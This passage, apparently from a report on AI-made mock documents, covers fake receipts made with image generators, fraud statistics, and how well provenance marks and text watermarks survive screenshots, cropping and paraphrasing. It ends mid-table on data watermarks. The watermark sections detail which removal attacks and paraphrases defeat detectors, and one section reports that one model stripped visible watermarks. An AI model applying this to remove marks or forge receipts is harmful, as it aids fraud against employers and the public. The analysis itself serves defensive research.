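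Replacing names also leaves behind whatever the rest of the text reveals. Duong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini guess patients' sex from clinical case descriptions after a tool had removed identifying details. They scored the guesses with AUC, which measures how well two groups are told apart (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The model scored 0.89, because the descriptions still contained words such as "she" and "husband". After their editing program had also neutralised such words, the model scored 0.72. Removing the words that refer most directly to a substantive marker probably also leaves some of the evidence.

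Replacing names to deceive readers doesn't have to be as thorough as replacing them to protect patients. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) describes a common standard that counts a person or place as protected only if the tool masks every mention, since one remaining name can be enough to identify a patient. One remaining "OVBC" in a mock press release altered to name a real council gives a careful reader reason to question it, but most readers would probably take it for a department they hadn't heard of.

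## Receipts from image generators and the marks they carry

Accounts departments usually receive receipts as pictures, and since 2025 some employees have submitted AI-generated ones. These receipts are the best-documented case of people using AI-made documents to deceive someone other than the model. Many were probably never mock documents in the strict sense, because the employee meant to deceive from the start. But a model can't easily distinguish that employee from a teacher who wants a sample for a worksheet, and it can make the same picture for both.

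### Receipts in spring 2025

Earlier image generators garbled much of the text in their pictures, which ruined any document that was mostly text. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* announced a new generator inside ChatGPT and promised precise, photorealistic results. Users soon posted receipts made with it, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* describes one person's examples of flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and prescriptions.

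For *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025), an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a receipt for two coffees from Philz Coffee, a real chain. The first version had no logo, none of the chain's own names for its coffees and an address that didn't exist. All three were unintended fictionality markers. After a few more prompts, the receipt became somewhat more believable, and ChatGPT added the real logo when the reporter asked for it.

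ChatGPT refused to copy a New Jersey driver's licence and instead offered a generic identity card with a fictional name and a real city. The reporter didn't find the card very convincing. The fictional name is a surface marker that anyone with an image editor could type over.

Other journalists found mistakes that gave the receipts away. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* noted that they looked too clean and sometimes contained arithmetic errors. The news site TechCrunch made an Applebee's restaurant receipt whose total had a comma instead of a decimal point and didn't match the prices above it. Black Dot Research's *Can fake receipts be generated on ChatGPT and used for fraud?* (2025) examined a receipt whose text ran straight across the creases in the paper. A French user got a far more realistic result by having ChatGPT edit a photograph of a genuine restaurant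 receipt, which already had real paper and folds.

Wrong sums are the most interesting of these mistakes, because readers can find them without knowing anything about the shop. If a receipt lists *n* items with quantities *q* and prices *p*, and the tax rate is *t*, then

total = (*q*₁*p*₁ + … + *qₙpₙ*)(1 + *t*).

A typing error can explain a date like 31 June, but a till calculates the total itself, so a wrong total is harder to explain as a mistake. It is still a surface marker, because correcting one number removes it. An invented tax is slightly harder to remove. Two $5.50 coffees with a 31% "beverage levy" come to $14.41. To replace the levy with an ordinary 8% tax, an editor has to change the name and rate, the tax from $3.41 to $0.88 and the total to $11.88. If the editor forgets the total, the receipt no longer adds up. But a language model can do the whole calculation at once, and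 most people don't check the addition on a coffee receipt.

Accidental mistakes also become rarer as generators improve. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) describes promised improvements in typography and a mode that reasons before it draws. Anyone who wants a mock receipt to look wrong now has to ask for that.

### OpenAI's defence

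Neowin's *OpenAI defends usage of improved image generator to create fake receipts* reports that OpenAI told TechCrunch it wanted to give users as much creative freedom as possible, and that fake receipts could help teach people about money. OpenAI told TechRadar that it monitors the images people make and acts on violations of its rules. It also said that every image includes C2PA metadata, a signed record in the file that identifies OpenAI's tools as its source. TechRadar's writer suggested other honest uses, such as illustrating articles and making props.

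Few of these uses need a real shop. Pupils can add up prices from an invented café as easily as from Philz, and a stage prop works with any name on it. The Resting Bridges Act made the mock press release less useful for some exercises, but an invented café would barely affect a lesson on reading receipts. OpenAI could have made invented businesses the default and kept most of the educational value. Instead, it relied on an origin mark that a person looking at the picture can't see.

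An invented café name on the receipt wouldn't have stopped much fraud. A manager approving a $12 claim is unlikely to look up the café, and a dishonest employee can ask another model for a receipt from a real café. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) estimates that a free generator can make a realistic receipt in less than a minute.

### Counting the fakes

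In April 2025, none of the researchers and security companies Axios asked had seen a clear case of fraud using images from the new generator. The most-quoted figures since then come from AppZen, which checks expense claims for companies and advertises its ability to detect fake receipts.

| Period | AI-made share of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0% |
| September 2025 | About 14% |
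| By mid-May 2026 | 70.8% |

The Financial Times reported the September figure, according to ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants. The latest figure is based on 1,471 AI-made receipts, totaling $148,143, that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted.

PYMNTS' headline wrongly presents this as 71% of all expense fraud. AppZen measured a share of the fake receipts that its own system caught, as Business2Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* explains. Much expense fraud involves no fake receipt, for instance when someone claims a family dinner as a business meal. According to CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's chief technology officer said that fakes were still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

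The starting point of 0% also means little, because the new generator was available for only the last week of March 2025. AppZen may have become better at recognising AI-made receipts since then, which would raise the share even if employees' behaviour stayed the same. But its system can't count the fakes it misses, which probably include the best AI-made ones. The rise is believable, but the exact share could be well off.

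The AI-made fakes claimed small sums, with an average of about $100 and a median of $32, compared with an average of $182 for older fakes based on templates. The total comes to about $199 per employee, or about $850 per company. AppZen thinks people choose low amounts to stay under the limits for automatic approval. Employees may also be faking receipts for lunches and taxi rides, which are cheap.

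A survey for Emburse, which sells expense software, suggests a far bigger problem. Atomik Research questioned 1,000 workers in the US and 1,000 in the UK online between 5 and 8 May 2026. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* reports that 40% of the US workers said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* reports 29% for the UK, but words the question more broadly, as generating or manipulating receipts.

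These results are hard to reconcile with AppZen's. If AppZen's 174 companies had only 100 employees each, the 745 people it caught would be about 4% of the workforce. The true share is probably much lower, because its customers include some of the world's largest companies. Either AppZen misses nearly all AI-made receipts, or the survey greatly overstates how common they are. The second seems more likely, since people who answer online surveys may click through quickly or misunderstand the question. Both companies benefit if employers worry about fake receipts.

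The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, provides more independent figures. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their organisations, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Expense claims featured in 13% of the cases. The median loss in those cases was $36,000, and the schemes typically ran for 18 months before detection. All the cases were serious enough to be investigated, so the figures are a poor guide to small frauds such as a single fake lunch receipt. ACFE doesn't separate AI-made documents from others, so its figures can't be used to confirm or refute AppZen's trend.

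In these figures, which cover fraud of all kinds, tips led to the discovery of 43% of cases and document examination to only about 5%. A marker on a receipt helps only if somebody examines the receipt, and the figures suggest that most investigations don't begin that way.

ACFE and SAS, a company that sells anti-fraud software, have also asked ACFE's members directly about AI. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 55% of respondents expected document forgery with generative AI to increase significantly over the next two years. Only 713 of the 77,392 members who received the survey (less than 1%) gave usable answers, and those who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply.

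### What screenshots, crops and printing do

An AI-made picture can have a visible mark, provenance metadata in the file, and a watermark in the pixels that only a detector can find. The table compares how ordinary handling affects each. The watermark entries assume one of the sturdier commercial systems.

| | Visible mark in a corner | Provenance metadata | Pixel watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Stays if it is in the frame | Lost | Usually stays |
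| Crop | Lost if the corner goes | Depends on the program | Usually stays, unless little of the picture is left |
| Printing and photographing | Stays | Lost | Uncertain |
| Conversion to another file type | Stays | Often lost | Usually stays, but heavy compression weakens it |

Google's Gemini puts a visible mark, a sparkle symbol, in the lower right corner of its pictures. In November 2025 Google announced that it would keep the symbol for free and mid-priced accounts but drop it for subscribers to its most expensive plan. In a picture of a receipt, that corner is likely to show tablecloth, so somebody who crops the picture to make the prices easier to read would remove the symbol without thinking about it.

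Metadata is even easier to lose, and people can remove C2PA metadata by accident, according to OpenAI's help page. A TechRadar writer said that exporting an image without metadata takes one click. The loss is particularly likely in expense claims, because employees routinely photograph paper receipts, screenshot emailed ones and combine several into a PDF. These habits also mean that most genuine receipts have no C2PA record, so a missing one isn't suspicious.

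A pixel watermark should last longer because it is part of the picture. Google claims that its own watermark, SynthID, remains detectable after cropping, colour changes, filters and lossy compression. Deliberate attacks are much more effective than these ordinary edits. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several published watermarking schemes, and detectors then found even the most resistant watermark in at most 43% of images.

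OpenAI has since added its own watermark. As with the picture of migrants on the M62, an accounts department couldn't tell from the watermark whether AI had made the whole receipt or only edited a photo of one. An employee who asks ChatGPT to brighten a dark photo of a genuine receipt may get the same watermark as one who asks it to change $12 to $72.

Some AI-made receipts have marks in the image and AppZen evidently detects others, so PYMNTS exaggerates when it argues that there is nothing in the image to detect. Its advice to check claims against card records instead is still good. If the company's card shows no payment to Philz that morning, it doesn't matter how real the receipt looks. The same kind of outside record exposes a false bridge closure. This check fails when the employee claims to have paid in cash or with a personal card. The company could then ask for a bank statement,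 but a generator can imitate that too.

### Asking a model to remove a mark

In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash would remove visible watermarks from stock photographs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined. All three models are now old, and it isn't clear how consistently their successors refuse such requests.

A refusal also depends on the model recognising that the request could remove the mark. Someone may ask for a tidier background or a closer crop without mentioning the symbol in the corner, and the model may redraw that corner anyway. People can also take a screenshot, which involves no model that could refuse.

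Invented details are harder for a model to protect than a printed warning. The word "specimen" across a receipt has an obvious purpose, which gives a model some reason not to remove it. An invented café name looks like any other, and people have many honest reasons to change the name on a document. A model that corrects a wrong total will probably treat the correction as help. It has little evidence that these details are deliberate unless the user explains them or it has access to the conversation in which someone chose them.

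If someone edits an AI-made receipt with another generator that marks its output, the new picture gets a new origin mark, even if the old one disappears. This gives origin marks an advantage over a fictional name or tax, which the second generator won't restore because it has no information that the original document was fictional. The advantage disappears if the last program to handle the picture is an ordinary image editor or a model that adds no marks.

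### The resistance that the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, so software that brightens a photograph of a receipt may not have to mark it. The grace period for older systems ends on 2 December.

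The Act doesn't specify how much handling a mark has to survive, but a voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several kinds of marking because no single technique was good enough. It listed cropping, compression and screen capture among the ordinary changes that marks should withstand. Metadata alone can't meet that standard, because a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata.

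California's AI Transparency Act uses stronger wording, requiring a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, who must also offer a free tool for detecting their own marks. Lawmakers postponed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rules. From 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows widely used standards, to the extent technically feasible.

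What "extraordinarily difficult" requires depends on how courts and regulators read the words about feasibility. If courts and regulators ask only for the best that current technology can do, a provider could comply with a watermark that specialists know how to defeat, but if they take "extraordinarily difficult" literally, it isn't clear that any existing image watermark qualifies. Neither law sets a figure, such as the share of marked images a detector must still recognise after a screenshot.

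California also requires providers to offer users a visible disclosure that is equally hard to remove, but users choose whether to include it. A teacher might well include it, but an employee faking a taxi receipt will not, so the visible mark will mostly appear on pictures that are not meant to deceive.

The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes might cover a fake receipt from a real café, because the Act's definition includes realistic images of existing objects, places and entities as well as people. But the duty is unlikely to deter someone who is already lying to an employer.

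The two laws differ most on text. European law covers it, although the code exempts very short passages from watermarking. European law also requires disclosure when AI-made text is published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. California's Act doesn't cover text, so it requires a hidden mark in a picture of a mock letter on a desk but not in the same letter as plain text.

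Both laws require marks of origin, which don't show whether a receipt is fictional. In Emburse's survey, 19% of US workers said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to raise the price of a real one and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a real purchase. Even a perfect origin mark would look the same on all of these receipts, so a company that rejected every marked receipt would also reject honest claims.

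## Hidden text watermarks after rewriting by a second model

When a second model rewrites a mock document, any mark in the wording may disappear. Researchers have repeatedly measured this loss in text watermarks, which are meant to last. Watermarks show a text's origin rather than its fictionality, but the measurements indicate how much damage rewriting does to such marks.

### Marks in the choice of words

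A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A word-choice watermark changes the scores before the draw. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest, and the software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of each token on the list. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMARK*, write the probability of a token *v* with score *ℓ* as

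*p*(*v*) = e^(*ℓ* + δ) / Λ if *v* is on the list, and e^*ℓ* / Λ if it isn't,

where Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If a model writing about the Ostrell Vale buses assigns equal probability to "road" and "route", and only "route" is on the list, a bonus of δ = 2 raises the probability of "route" from 50% to 88%. Readers are unlikely to notice, because either word reads naturally. The bonus has little effect when one word is nearly certain. If "Council" has a probability of 99.9% after "Ostrell Vale Borough", the bonus raises the probability of a listed alternative only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

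Names, dates and stock phrases contain almost none of the watermark. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a model can't watermark its answer if the prompt allows only one good answer. A receipt comes close to that, because the items and prices fix nearly everything on it, while the wording of a press release can vary more.

To detect the mark, someone with the key counts how many tokens are on the list. Any text contains some of them by chance, so the detector measures the surplus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, use the score

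*z* = (*X* − *np*₀) / √(*np*₀(1 − *p*₀)),

where *X* is the number of favoured tokens, *n* the total and *p*₀ the share expected by chance.

If the list of favoured words contains half the vocabulary and each word counts as one token, an unmarked press release of 150 words would contain about 75 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A watermarked release with 100 favoured words has a *z* of 25/6.1, or about 4.1. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts would easily flag this release, because its threshold is a *z* of about 2.33, or 90 favoured words.

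If a second model rewrites the release without knowing the list, about half of its new words will be on the list by chance. If 40% of the original words survive, the count falls to about 85 and *z* to 1.6, and the detector misses the text. In general, if a share *s* of the words survives, *z* falls to about *s* times its old value. Longer texts are easier to detect because *z* grows with the square root of the number of words. In a 600-word release with the same density of favoured words, the same rewrite would reduce *z* from 8.2 to 3.3, which is still enough for detection.

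Most real schemes are more fragile than this example because they choose a new list at each position, based on the tokens just before it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives three to five preceding tokens as typical for KGW, a widely used scheme from 2023. A surviving word then counts only if the words before it survived too. If 60% of the words survive, independently of each other, and the list depends on three preceding words, only 0.6⁴ of the surplus remains, or 13%. With one fixed list, 60% would remain, and the detector would barely catch the 150-word release. Real paraphrases keep whole phrases, so the share that remains lies somewhere between the two.

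### Marks in the meaning of sentences

A meaning-based watermark works on whole sentences. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and another program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers act as coordinates, so sentences with similar meanings lie close together in an abstract space. The secret key marks out a region of that space, and the software keeps a candidate that falls inside it. "Buses will use Mill Road" and "Mill Road will be the bus route" should lie close together, so swapping words damages this watermark less than one based on word choice.

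SAMARK, the scheme Huo and colleagues propose, takes a lot of computation, generating about 47 tokens for every token it keeps. It accepts a sentence only if the numbers representing it point the right way along two secret directions, which about a quarter of candidates would do by chance.

Earlier meaning-based schemes had a weakness similar to KGW's, because the region for each sentence depended on the sentence before it. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the original. When a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the next sentence follows a different one than before, and the detector checks it against the wrong region. Paraphrasing reduced the share of marked texts that the detector caught for one such scheme, SemStamp, from 91% to 22%, with the detector allowed to wrongly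 flag 5% of unmarked texts. Deleting a random fifth of the sentences instead reduced the share to about half.

Li and colleagues' detector tries to undo such changes. Making one change at a time, it merges each pair of neighbouring sentences and splits each sentence, then keeps the version that best fits the secret pattern. The body of the Ostrell Vale release has eight sentences, so this produces 16 versions, including the unchanged text. Huo and colleagues instead use the same region for every sentence in a text, so the order of the sentences no longer matters.

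A meaning-based watermark is not a substantive marker, because nothing else in the document depends on which acceptable sentence the software kept. It also lasts only as long as the meaning stays the same. If someone rewrites the mock release so that the bridge closes for repairs, most of its sentences mean something new, and nothing keeps them in the secret region.

### The impossibility theorem

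Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it withstands only certain specified changes. At a minimum, a detector must still recognise copied and pasted text. A strong watermark would withstand any change an attacker with limited computing power could make without noticeably spoiling the text. They proved that no strong watermark can exist if two assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text still answers the prompt as well as the original did. Zhang and colleagues think this is realistic because checking a text should be easier than writing one, and the attacker could even use the watermarked model to do the checking. The other assumption is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can turn the original into almost any other good answer.

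The proof imagines all the good answers to a prompt. A detector that rarely accuses innocent texts can treat only a small share of these answers as marked. The attacker starts from a marked answer, tries a random change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good answers. After enough steps, the attacker is about equally likely to have reached a given answer from any starting point, so the result no longer depends on the watermark. If the detector wrongly flags a share α of unmarked texts, and ε measures how much the starting point still matters, the chance that it flags the final text is at most about

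α + ε.

The attacker doesn't need the key or even the name of the scheme.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the influence of the walk's starting point fades. Harel-Canada and colleagues explain that the required number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when that influence fades slowly. (Formally, *g* is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of step probabilities.) This factor is 100 for a *g* of 0.99 and 10,000 for a *g* of 0.9999. Nobody can calculate *g* for real texts, because there are far too many possible answers.

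The theorem doesn't require the attacker to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hide an essay's origin needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. Someone who turns the Ostrell Vale release into a fake is in much the same position, because any believable closure notice will do. But the attacker in the theorem has only models weaker than the watermarked one. An attacker with an equally good model that adds no watermark could request a new text, as in the fresh-document baseline.

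Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three word-level watermarks in news texts by Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. All three final averages are below 1.645, the threshold for a detector that wrongly flags 5% of texts. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and its average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 show a slight preference for the originals. These scores are a language model's judgments and cover only texts from which the attack had removed the mark.

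### A test of the assumptions

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on texts by Llama 3.1 70B, such as 500-word news articles, watermarked with KGW or one of two schemes that take some account of meaning. They altered words, short passages, sentences or whole documents. The longest attacks consisted of 1,000 small changes.

Researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them, and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the theorem's random walk had removed all trace of its starting point, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 identified the source in all but 53 of 4,555 cases, and stronger models solved the rest.

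The texts were therefore still far from a random draw, but this doesn't mean that their watermarks survived. A news article can lose its watermark and still obviously be about the same climate summit. For mock documents, staying recognisable may matter more than keeping the watermark, because the recognisable content includes any substantive markers. But a stranger usually has no original to compare with, and would have to notice without help that the Keeper of Spans is odd.

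The researchers also doubt that small changes can always lead from one good text to another. Their example is turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, which would produce muddled mixtures of the two along the way. Editing a mock release with a substantive marker poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an editor first changes the reason for the closure to repairs, the councillor still says that the engineers found no fault. Editing one sentence at a time therefore leaves the draft contradictory for a while, but a model that rewrites the whole page can avoid this.

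The assumption about judging quality also fared poorly when tested. People compared 795 altered texts with their originals, and the researchers checked how well automatic judges matched their verdicts. The best judge, a specially trained GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4. The abstract describes this as 77% accuracy, but F1 combines two kinds of error and isn't the share of correct answers. That judge cost too much to guide attacks with hundreds of steps, so the researchers used a cheaper one that scored 69.8. A current model would probably judge better, which would help the attacker.

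On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts. Volunteers then reviewed up to 20 of the successes for each combination of watermark and attack, and on average judged about 40% of them at least as good as the original. Correcting for this lowered the success rate to 10.5%.

Both averages include attacks that hardly ever worked. The most successful type of edit removed the mark from about 50% of texts across the three watermarks, or 25% after the correction. Against the weakest watermark, it removed the mark from 75%, or 49% after the correction. An attacker who knew which edits worked best would use those, so the 10.5% figure underestimates what a capable attacker could do. Requiring the text to stay as good as the original is also strict for this purpose, because a forged council notice can be slightly clumsier than the original and still convince people.

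### Detection after an ordinary paraphrase

The random walk attack is slow. One version took 213 seconds per step, or about six hours for 100 steps, whereas a model can paraphrase a page in seconds. Ordinary paraphrasing is also far more likely in everyday use, because people ask models to reword text for many honest reasons.

Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, trained a word-choice watermark into a few of the many sub-networks that make up certain language models. They wanted the watermark to survive theft of the model, since a thief could switch off one added by separate software. The detector caught 95.3% of one model's texts and 91.6% of another's. After a small model paraphrased each text once, the detection rates fell to 34.9% and 57.0%. Further training of the stolen models lowered the rates less, to 60.4% and 65.5%.

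The paraphrases stayed close to the originals in meaning. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1, a paraphrase and its original scored 0.63, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, report a similar loss for a watermark trained into a whole model. Their detector caught 92% of the texts before paraphrasing, 32% after one paraphrase and 17% after three.

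Liu and colleagues studied watermarks that a user adds by prompting the model to use words from a list, use words that begin with certain letters, or write sentences whose first letters spell a secret string. This requires no access to the model's inner workings. ICML, a machine-learning conference, used a similar idea in 2026 to find reviewers who had let AI models write their reviews, and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total.

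Ready-made models varied in how well they followed such instructions. None of the 14 models Liu and colleagues tested used the listed words often enough for reliable detection. Gemini 3 Pro followed the rule about initial letters perfectly, but its writing became much worse. Most of the models could write the acrostic. A teacher could therefore ask for a mock press release in which the first letters of the first seven sentences spell FICTION. Anyone who knew about the acrostic could check it without software, but other readers would probably never notice it.

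Liu and colleagues then trained a model to follow all three instructions and tested how well its watermarks survived rewriting. They measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Mark | Unaltered | Three paraphrases | Summarised, then expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a list | 0.993 | 0.853 | 0.757 |
| Initial letters of words | 0.999 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| Initial letters of sentences | 0.999 | 0.796 | 0.597 |

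Detection of the acrostic fell close to chance after summarising, presumably because a summary merges and drops sentences, and the expanded version starts its new sentences with other letters. If the first letters of the sentences in a teacher's mock document spelled FICTION, the acrostic would survive copying into an email but probably not a request for a shorter version.

### Why the figures differ

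A detector with a high AUC may still miss most marked texts when false alarms must be rare. Xue and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for their watermark after one paraphrasing program, and the 32% detection rate after another. These figures are closer than they look. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to catching 57% of marked texts when the detector may wrongly flag 5% of unmarked ones, but only 30% when it may wrongly flag 1%. By the same calculation, the acrostic's AUC of 0.597 would mean catching about 2% of marked texts at the 1% limit.

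The next table therefore leaves out AUC and lists the share of marked texts that each detector caught before and after one paraphrase.

| Test | Kind of mark | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Lintelo and colleagues, two models | Word choice | 1% | 95%, 92% | 35%, 57% |
| Xue and colleagues | Word choice | 1% | 92% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues, three instructions | Words, letters, acrostic | 1% | 94–100% | 45–63% |
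| Li and colleagues, on SemStamp | Meaning | 5% | 91% | 22% |
| Huo and colleagues, on SAMARK | Meaning | 1% | 94–99% | 73–90% |

SAMARK did best, even though Huo and colleagues chose a paraphrase that avoided the original wording. In the same test, detectors caught 27% to 46% of texts watermarked with KGW and 10% to 25% of those watermarked with the text version of Google's SynthID. With a lighter paraphrase, they caught 56% to 78% of the KGW texts, so the thoroughness of the rewrite can matter as much as the choice of watermark. Huo and colleagues were also testing their own scheme, and other teams may find attacks they didn't think of. SemStamp also seemed robust until people tried stronger paraphrasers.

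Text length also matters, though less consistently than the formula for *z* implies. Te Lintelo and colleagues' detector caught only about half of 100-token texts, even without a paraphrase. Xue and colleagues' detector, with a threshold set for short texts, caught 93.5% at that length on one model. The Ostrell Vale release has perhaps 200 tokens, and the EU's code of practice requires no watermark on texts shorter than about that length.

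An attacker who knows more about the mark can remove it more often. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' test, the average success rate before human review would have risen from 26% to 36% if the attacker could have watched the detector's score and stopped at the best moment. Liu and colleagues tested a model trained on 100 marked texts to remove watermarks, and over 97% of its rewrites escaped detection.

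In that result, a rewrite could lose most of the original's substance and still count as a success. When Liu and colleagues counted only rewrites that kept nearly all of it, the success rates for the three marks fell to 1%, 37% and 7%. By that standard, the trained remover did no better than an ordinary paraphrase. Optimistic and pessimistic studies of watermarks disagree in large part because they differ in how much of the text the attacker has to preserve.

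### What rewriting costs in accuracy

Liu and colleagues also had a language model judge how much of the original content survived, from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant every substantive claim, name, number and qualification was still there, and 3 meant several substantive points were missing. Ordinary paraphrases averaged about 4.95, and the trained remover averaged between 3.4 and 3.6. In a separate score for whether the surviving content had kept its meaning, paraphrases got nearly full marks and the remover got about 4.3.

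DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues' test of edits and their reversals, suggests a greater loss. If both edits in a pair did equal damage, the best models' scores of 94% to 97% would mean that a single edit preserved about 97% to 98.5% of the document. But those documents were much longer than a press release, so the figures may not apply to a single page. Liu and colleagues' results are probably a better guide because their texts had at most 600 tokens. They suggest that paraphrasing one page once loses very little.

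A deceiver may not mind if a rewrite loses some content. In a watermark study, a rewrite that drops half the content counts as damaged, whereas a deceiver would be glad to lose the sentences in the Ostrell Vale release that depend on the fictional law. A careless rewrite is as likely to drop the date or the bus route, but the deceiver knows which facts the fake needs and can put them back.

### Hidden marks and visible markers

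An ordinary paraphrase probably damages a hidden watermark more than a visible fictional element. In Liu and colleagues' test, a single paraphrase hid the mark from the detector in 37% to 55% of texts, yet ordinary paraphrases kept almost every claim, name and number. The Keeper of Spans and the Resting Bridges Act are claims and names, so they would very likely survive a paraphrase meant only to smooth the prose. However, the experiment didn't involve invented names, and a model might "correct" one as if it were a mistake, as it might correct the date 31 June.

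Editing by hand has the opposite effect. Replacing the council's fictional name in the mock release removes that marker but leaves the watermark, because the edit changes only a few words and names hold little of a word-choice watermark anyway. Copying the body of the release into an email loses the label at the bottom, but the watermark survives because the words don't change.

A deceiver can see when a visible marker is gone. If the marker is a watermark with a secret detector, the deceiver has to guess whether the rewrite removed it, and may rewrite more than necessary or give up. Most readers can't check for the watermark either, since only the holder of the key can run the detector. Someone living in the real counterpart of Ostrell Vale can't test a letter for a watermark, but can look up the Resting Bridges Act, as anyone can.

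A watermark is a statistical surplus of favoured words, and once that surplus falls below the threshold, the detector doesn't flag the text, even if many of those words remain. But a single leftover invented name, such as "Ostrell Vale", can expose an altered press release if the reader notices it.

A reader with access to a detector also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is a watermarked mock letter that someone has paraphrased, and the detector catches 35% of such letters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 letters, it would flag 35 of the 100 mock letters and 999 of the rest, so about 97% of its warnings would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the mock letters. An invented law, such as the Resting Bridges Act, produces hardly any false alarms because genuine council letters don't cite it.

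## Invented facts compared with inserted strings

A paraphrase can erase a hidden watermark and still leave almost every claim in place, which suggests that a marker lasts longer as a fact than as a pattern of words. Researchers have compared the two more directly in training data for language models. Copyright holders who want to show that a company trained a model on their texts can plant something unique in the texts, then test whether the model has memorised it. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared planted descriptions of an invented "Heritage Pie" from Argentina with random strings and repeated stock text. No other experiment tests more closely whether a marker lasts longer in the content than attached to it.

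### How the pie identifies a model

To invent a fact, the researchers pick a category, such as food, clothing or buildings, and have a language model make up a plausible name for an item in that category. They choose a few attributes for the item, have the model list 50 real possibilities for each attribute, and pick one at random. One invented item, the Heritage Pie, comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then writes passages about each item.

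The random choice is what makes a statistical test possible. A model that has never processed the passages has no particular reason to link the pie with Argentina rather than France, and four lists of 50 allow 6.25 million combinations. The researchers measure the model's loss on the planted statement, which is lower the more probable the model rates the words. They do the same for 1,000 control statements with other countries and ingredients, and calculate

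*z* = (loss on the planted statement − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the control losses. Memorisation lowers the loss, so a strongly negative *z* is evidence that the model trained on the passages. A model that hadn't would score below −1.7 only about 5% of the time.

In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, *z* passed that threshold at every passage length once the data included at least 256 passages about the pie. The researchers also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter model further on text that included 1,000 such passages. Its *z* was −5.4, and still −4.6 after more training on trivia questions. Asked about the pie, the model gave the right country or ingredient 76.5% of the time, so an outsider could run the test through an ordinary chat window.

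### Three marks and three filters

Companies usually remove duplicates from training data, which may also remove a mark. Cui and colleagues put each kind of mark into 10 million tokens of training text and tried three filters.

The exact-match filter deletes a long run of words, for example 50, if it also appears in another document. The near-duplicate filter compares whole documents, using

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one document into the other) / (length of the longer document),

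and treats a pair above 0.8 as duplicates. The researchers designed the adversarial filter for somebody who wants to find the marks. It counts how often each run of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurs, measures how predictable a language model finds the run, and picks out runs that differ from the rest of the data on these two measures.

| | Random string | Template text | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
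| Number and length | 10 copies, 10 characters each | 25 copies, 100 tokens each | 25 different passages, 100 tokens each |
| Position | Inside existing documents | Inside existing documents | Separate documents |
| Exact-match filter | Pass | Fail: about half the copies removed | Pass |
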